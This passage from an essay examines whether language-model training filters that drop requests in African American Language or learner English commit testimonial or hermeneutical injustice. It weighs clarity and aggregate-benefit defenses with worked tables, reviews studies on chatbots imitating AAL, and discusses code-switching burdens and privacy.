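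Fricker's definition of testimonial injustice requires prejudice. She imagines an ethicist who gives a colleague's views on moral theory too little weight because a website lists him under medical sciences and she takes him for a medical doctor. Fricker calls this an innocent error, and says that even if the web search had been hopelessly careless, the result would be a stupid mistake rather than a testimonial injustice. McWilliams explains in *Testimonial Injustice and the Nature of Epistemic Injustice* that the wrong is always culpable on Fricker's account. A statistical filter has no ill will toward Turkish speakers, so it can't commit this wrong by itself.

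Fricker doesn't require conscious prejudice. Stereotypes can sway people who sincerely reject them, but there is still a person whose perception the stereotype distorts. Social power can also operate without anyone exercising it, as when a group tends not to vote although nobody in particular excludes it, but this is an example of power in general, not of a listener misjudging a speaker.

The claim that a filter can reproduce the effects of people's prejudice is easier to defend. If human raters marked down answers in AAL because they thought the dialect sounded ignorant, a reward model trained on their ratings could give such answers low scores across millions of requests. *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI* (2024) uses the term "amplified testimonial injustice" for AI that magnifies biased views from its training data. Mollema (2025) lists the "discriminatory automation of testimonial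 prejudice" among the sources of epistemic injustice in AI.

*Testimonial Injustice and the Ideology Which Produces It* (Lowe, 2024) develops the view that prejudice against *what* people say, and not only against who they are, can cause testimonial injustice. If this is right, a team that filtered out questions about welfare benefits because it thought them trivial could wrong the people who ask them, even without knowing who they were. Developers would then have a weaker excuse in saying that their filter uses only the text of a request and has no information about who wrote it.

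Whether dropping a request is unfair also depends on what the developer knows. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Injustice* retells the story of Solomon, a boy in an isolated community who grows up believing that women are poor at abstract thought. He becomes irrational only when he goes to university, studies beside very capable women and still keeps the belief. A developer who leaves a filter unchanged after seeing an audit that shows it misjudges learners has also ignored counter-evidence. But prejudice in Fricker's sense resists evidence because of bad feeling toward a group, while the developer may only want to save money. Such indifference is a different wrong, though it can do as much damage.

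A person who relies on a score can commit testimonial injustice more directly. The BMJ's *How much credibility does my testimony deserve?* (2023) argues that doctors may trust a machine-learning risk score over a patient's own account without good reason. In that case a doctor hears the patient and disbelieves them, whereas no one hears the tenant when a filter drops their message.

*Testimonial Injustice and Mutual Recognition* offers a test that is easier to apply to a developer. It holds that prejudiced listeners wrong speakers because the listeners can't justify their response on principles that the speakers couldn't reasonably reject. The paper is about prejudice, but we can apply the same test to any filter by asking how the developer could justify it to the tenant. The developer would most likely say that the request was unclear and that filtering makes the model better for everyone.

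### "Your request was unclear"

A model learns little from an unclear request, whoever wrote it. If the model has to guess what the user wants, training on its answers partly rewards lucky guesses. A developer can apply the same standard to fluent and hesitant writers, and RIP's benchmark gains support doing so.

The defense of dropping unclear requests assumes that the filter can tell them from requests the model understands poorly. Filters usually rely on other models to make this distinction. The reward models that Mire and colleagues tested did worse with African American Language (AAL) than with mainstream English, and so did the Llama model that wrote RIP's answers. Newer reward models gave mixed results, so developers would have to test the particular model they use.

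People's judgments of a text also depend on what they know about dialects. *Language (Technology) is Power* describes a 2019 study in which some annotators learned about possible dialect differences before labeling tweets. Those annotators were significantly less likely than the others to call tweets with AAL features offensive. The study was about offensiveness, but a reader who doesn't know a dialect could also mistake it for unclear writing.

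A fairer test of clarity is whether somebody who knows the writer's kind of English could answer without guessing:

| Request | Kind of English | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| "My landlord be turning off the heat. Write him a text telling him to stop." | AAL | Nothing |
| "landlord not give back my deposit 3 month already, how i can write letter for him" | Learner | Very little, because the context shows who should get the letter |
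| "write script for delegating fb group" | Abbreviated | Whether "script" means a program or a message |
| "Could you kindly assist me with my deposit?" | Fluent | Almost everything |

The clarity defense can justify dropping the last two requests, one of which is in perfect English, but not the first, which is only phrased differently. The tenant's request is closer to the first than to the last, since "for him" is ambiguous alone but not after a sentence about a landlord who has kept a deposit. A model that misinterprets it should be trained on more requests like it. The defense also doesn't support RIP's length test, because a short letter doesn't mean the request was unclear.

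A request can also lack information through no fault of the writer. Fricker's other kind of epistemic injustice, *hermeneutical injustice*, arises when society lacks the concepts people need to make sense of their experience. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of postpartum depression before it was recognized. A woman who had it could describe her feelings but couldn't name the problem, so her message to a chatbot would have seemed vague. A filter that dropped such messages would leave the model with little training on problems that have no name yet.

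### "The better model helps everyone"

The other answer is that learners lose more requests but gain more from the better model. This justifies the filter only if the model improves on what people actually ask, not just on benchmarks, and the improvement reaches the people whose requests the filter drops. There must also be no alternative that serves those people much better while serving everyone else almost as well.

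A hypothetical example shows how much the alternative matters. Suppose nine in ten users write fluently, one in ten is still learning the language, and a developer measures how often each of three models gives a good answer.

| Training data | Fluent writers | Learners | Average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 80% | 70% | 79.0% | 10 points |
| One strict cutoff | 84% | 68% | 82.4% | 16 points |
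| A separate cutoff for each group | 83% | 71% | 81.8% | 12 points |

Anyone who cares only about the average will choose the strict cutoff. Prioritarians, who hold that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is, give extra weight to learners' results. Compared with no filter, the strict cutoff gains 4 points for each fluent writer and loses 2 for each learner. Because there are nine times as many fluent writers, a prioritarian would reject it only if a point for a learner counted more than 18 times as much as a point for a fluent writer. Compared with separate cutoffs, the strict cutoff gains only 1 point for each fluent writer and loses 3 for each learner, so any weight above 3 is enough to reject it. A developer who compares the strict cutoff only with no filter therefore makes it look much easier to justify than it is.

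Someone who takes the stricter view that only the worst-off group matters would reject the strict cutoff in both comparisons. Someone who objects to the gap itself would have to choose no filter, because the gap is smallest there, even though separate cutoffs serve both groups better. That choice would be hard to justify to learners, who would get a worse model just to narrow the gap.

Training can help everyone and still widen a gap, as supervised training did in Ryan and colleagues' word-guessing game. A prioritarian would welcome that training but ask whether different data could have helped the Indian players more, since they gained least.

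"Learner" is also only a rough guide to who is worst off. A learner may be a well-paid engineer, and a native speaker with low literacy may struggle far more. Higher scores on Arena-Hard can't show that the defense holds for the tenant. To show that, the developer would have to measure how well the old and new models serve people who write like the tenant.

### Being understood and being imitated

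Including a group's requests can have downsides for the group. For example, a model might start to imitate the group's language, which many speakers don't want.

For *Not Like Us, Hunty* (2025), Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues recruited 498 Black Americans who speak AAL. Each participant watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the color of a woman's watch. For one video, they could accept suggestions from a chatbot that wrote in standard English, and for the other, from one that wrote in AAL. Both chatbots gave answers prepared in advance. Participants preferred the standard English chatbot (Cohen's *d* = 0.44), trusted it somewhat more (*d* = 0.19) and accepted slightly more of its suggestions (*d* = 0.12).

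One participant wrote that the AAL chatbot "sounds like a joke and not natural". Another disliked the idea of AI using AAL, especially if the programmer wasn't Black. Others enjoyed the chatbot, and one said its answers "felt more like me talking". The study used only ten AAL phrases, so some participants may have disliked those phrases rather than the idea of a chatbot using AAL.

In *Finding A Voice*, Finch, Paek and colleagues (2025) had three language models rewrite a chatbot's side of 100 conversations in light, medium and heavy African American Language (AAL). Twelve students who regularly use AAL rated the standard English version best on every trait, including trustworthiness and suitability for its role. The heavy versions did worst, probably because they relied on respelling words to suggest pronunciation. In a spoken test with eight raters, the highest-rated version used an African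 American voice to read standard English. The raters judged finished conversations and didn't talk to the chatbots themselves.

In *My LLM might Mimic AAE*, Sandoval, Acquaye and colleagues (2025) surveyed 104 Black Americans, who mostly wanted either mainstream English or a way to switch dialects. They preferred mainstream English for email and were more open to a model automatically matching their dialect in text messages. In a separate test, 228 Black Americans rated model-written AAL that continued real interviews and tweets. On average, they found it about as authentic as the human originals and mostly not mocking, although they slightly agreed that Llama's tweets mocked Black speakers. So a model may write passable AAL that people still don't want from an assistant.

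All three studies varied how a chatbot writes, so they give a developer no reason to drop AAL requests. People who don't want a chatbot to talk like them may still want it to understand them. *Should AI Mimic People?* (Basoah, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found both wishes in interviews with 13 Black Americans about writing tools. One participant expected autocorrect to change "on fleek", slang for "perfect", to "flake", and said the tools weren't "built for us". Another called ChatGPT's attempt to continue a story in the participant's style "almost disrespectful" and compared its language to 1970s films. A few did want tools that could write AAL.

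Developers can largely teach a model to read African American Language (AAL) without teaching it to write AAL, because in supervised training, an AAL request with a mainstream English answer usually gives the model practice only in reading it. This doesn't hold when developers train simulated users on the same requests, because a simulated user has to write like the people it imitates.

Companies can also use AAL to build characters. Meta launched AI profiles on Instagram and Facebook in 2023 and shut them down after they went viral in 2025. According to *Stereotypically Yours* (2026), the episode set off a public debate about chatbots with a racial identity, and models tend to portray minority characters in exaggerated and reductive ways. A developer who collects AAL requests to help models understand AAL could promise not to use them to build characters.

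### The work of switching

If chatbots understand only mainstream English well, speakers of African American Language (AAL) can switch to it, and many already do. A developer's measurements could then show equal service, because everyone who switches gets a good answer, but they would leave out the effort of switching.

Some of that work is small but constant, such as undoing autocorrect's changes in a message to a friend. Speech can take more work. Sandoval and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which speech recognizers from large technology companies had error rates of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) studied experiences with speech recognition in four American communities. African American and Native American participants were the most aware of the burden of switching, for themselves and for their communities. Some participants talked about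 giving up on technology that didn't meet their expectations.

People sometimes want to switch styles. Several of the 13 interviewees valued tools that made their writing more professional, and people have good reasons to write differently to a friend and an employer. But having to switch to be understood is unfair when other users can write as they please. Switching also leaves less AAL in the logs used to train the next model, so it looks as if few people need that model to understand AAL.

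The tenant doesn't have this option, since someone who could switch to fluent English wouldn't need the help.

### Privacy and surveillance

To represent people whose writing is rare in the data well, a developer would have to use a larger share of their messages. If a developer trains on one in fifty WildChat requests and wants AAL to make up 1.2% of them instead of 0.12%, it has to use about one in five of the AAL requests. AAL speakers' messages would then be ten times as likely as the average user's to end up in the training data, including anything they reveal about health, money or family.

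A system that processes a dialect well could also help someone find its speakers. *Language (Technology) is Power* asks whether language technology shifts power toward oppressive institutions by making surveillance or censorship easier. The answer depends on who uses the system. Leaving African American Language out of a chatbot's training data wouldn't stop a government from training a dialect detector on public posts.

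These risks are reasons to ask people before using their messages, rather than let a quality filter decide for them. A filter that drops a message for its grammar protects the writer's privacy only by accident, and it keeps an equally private message from a neighbor who writes fluently. The tenant may want the next model to understand "for him" but not want it trained on this dispute. A developer can respect both wishes by paying other learners to write similar requests.
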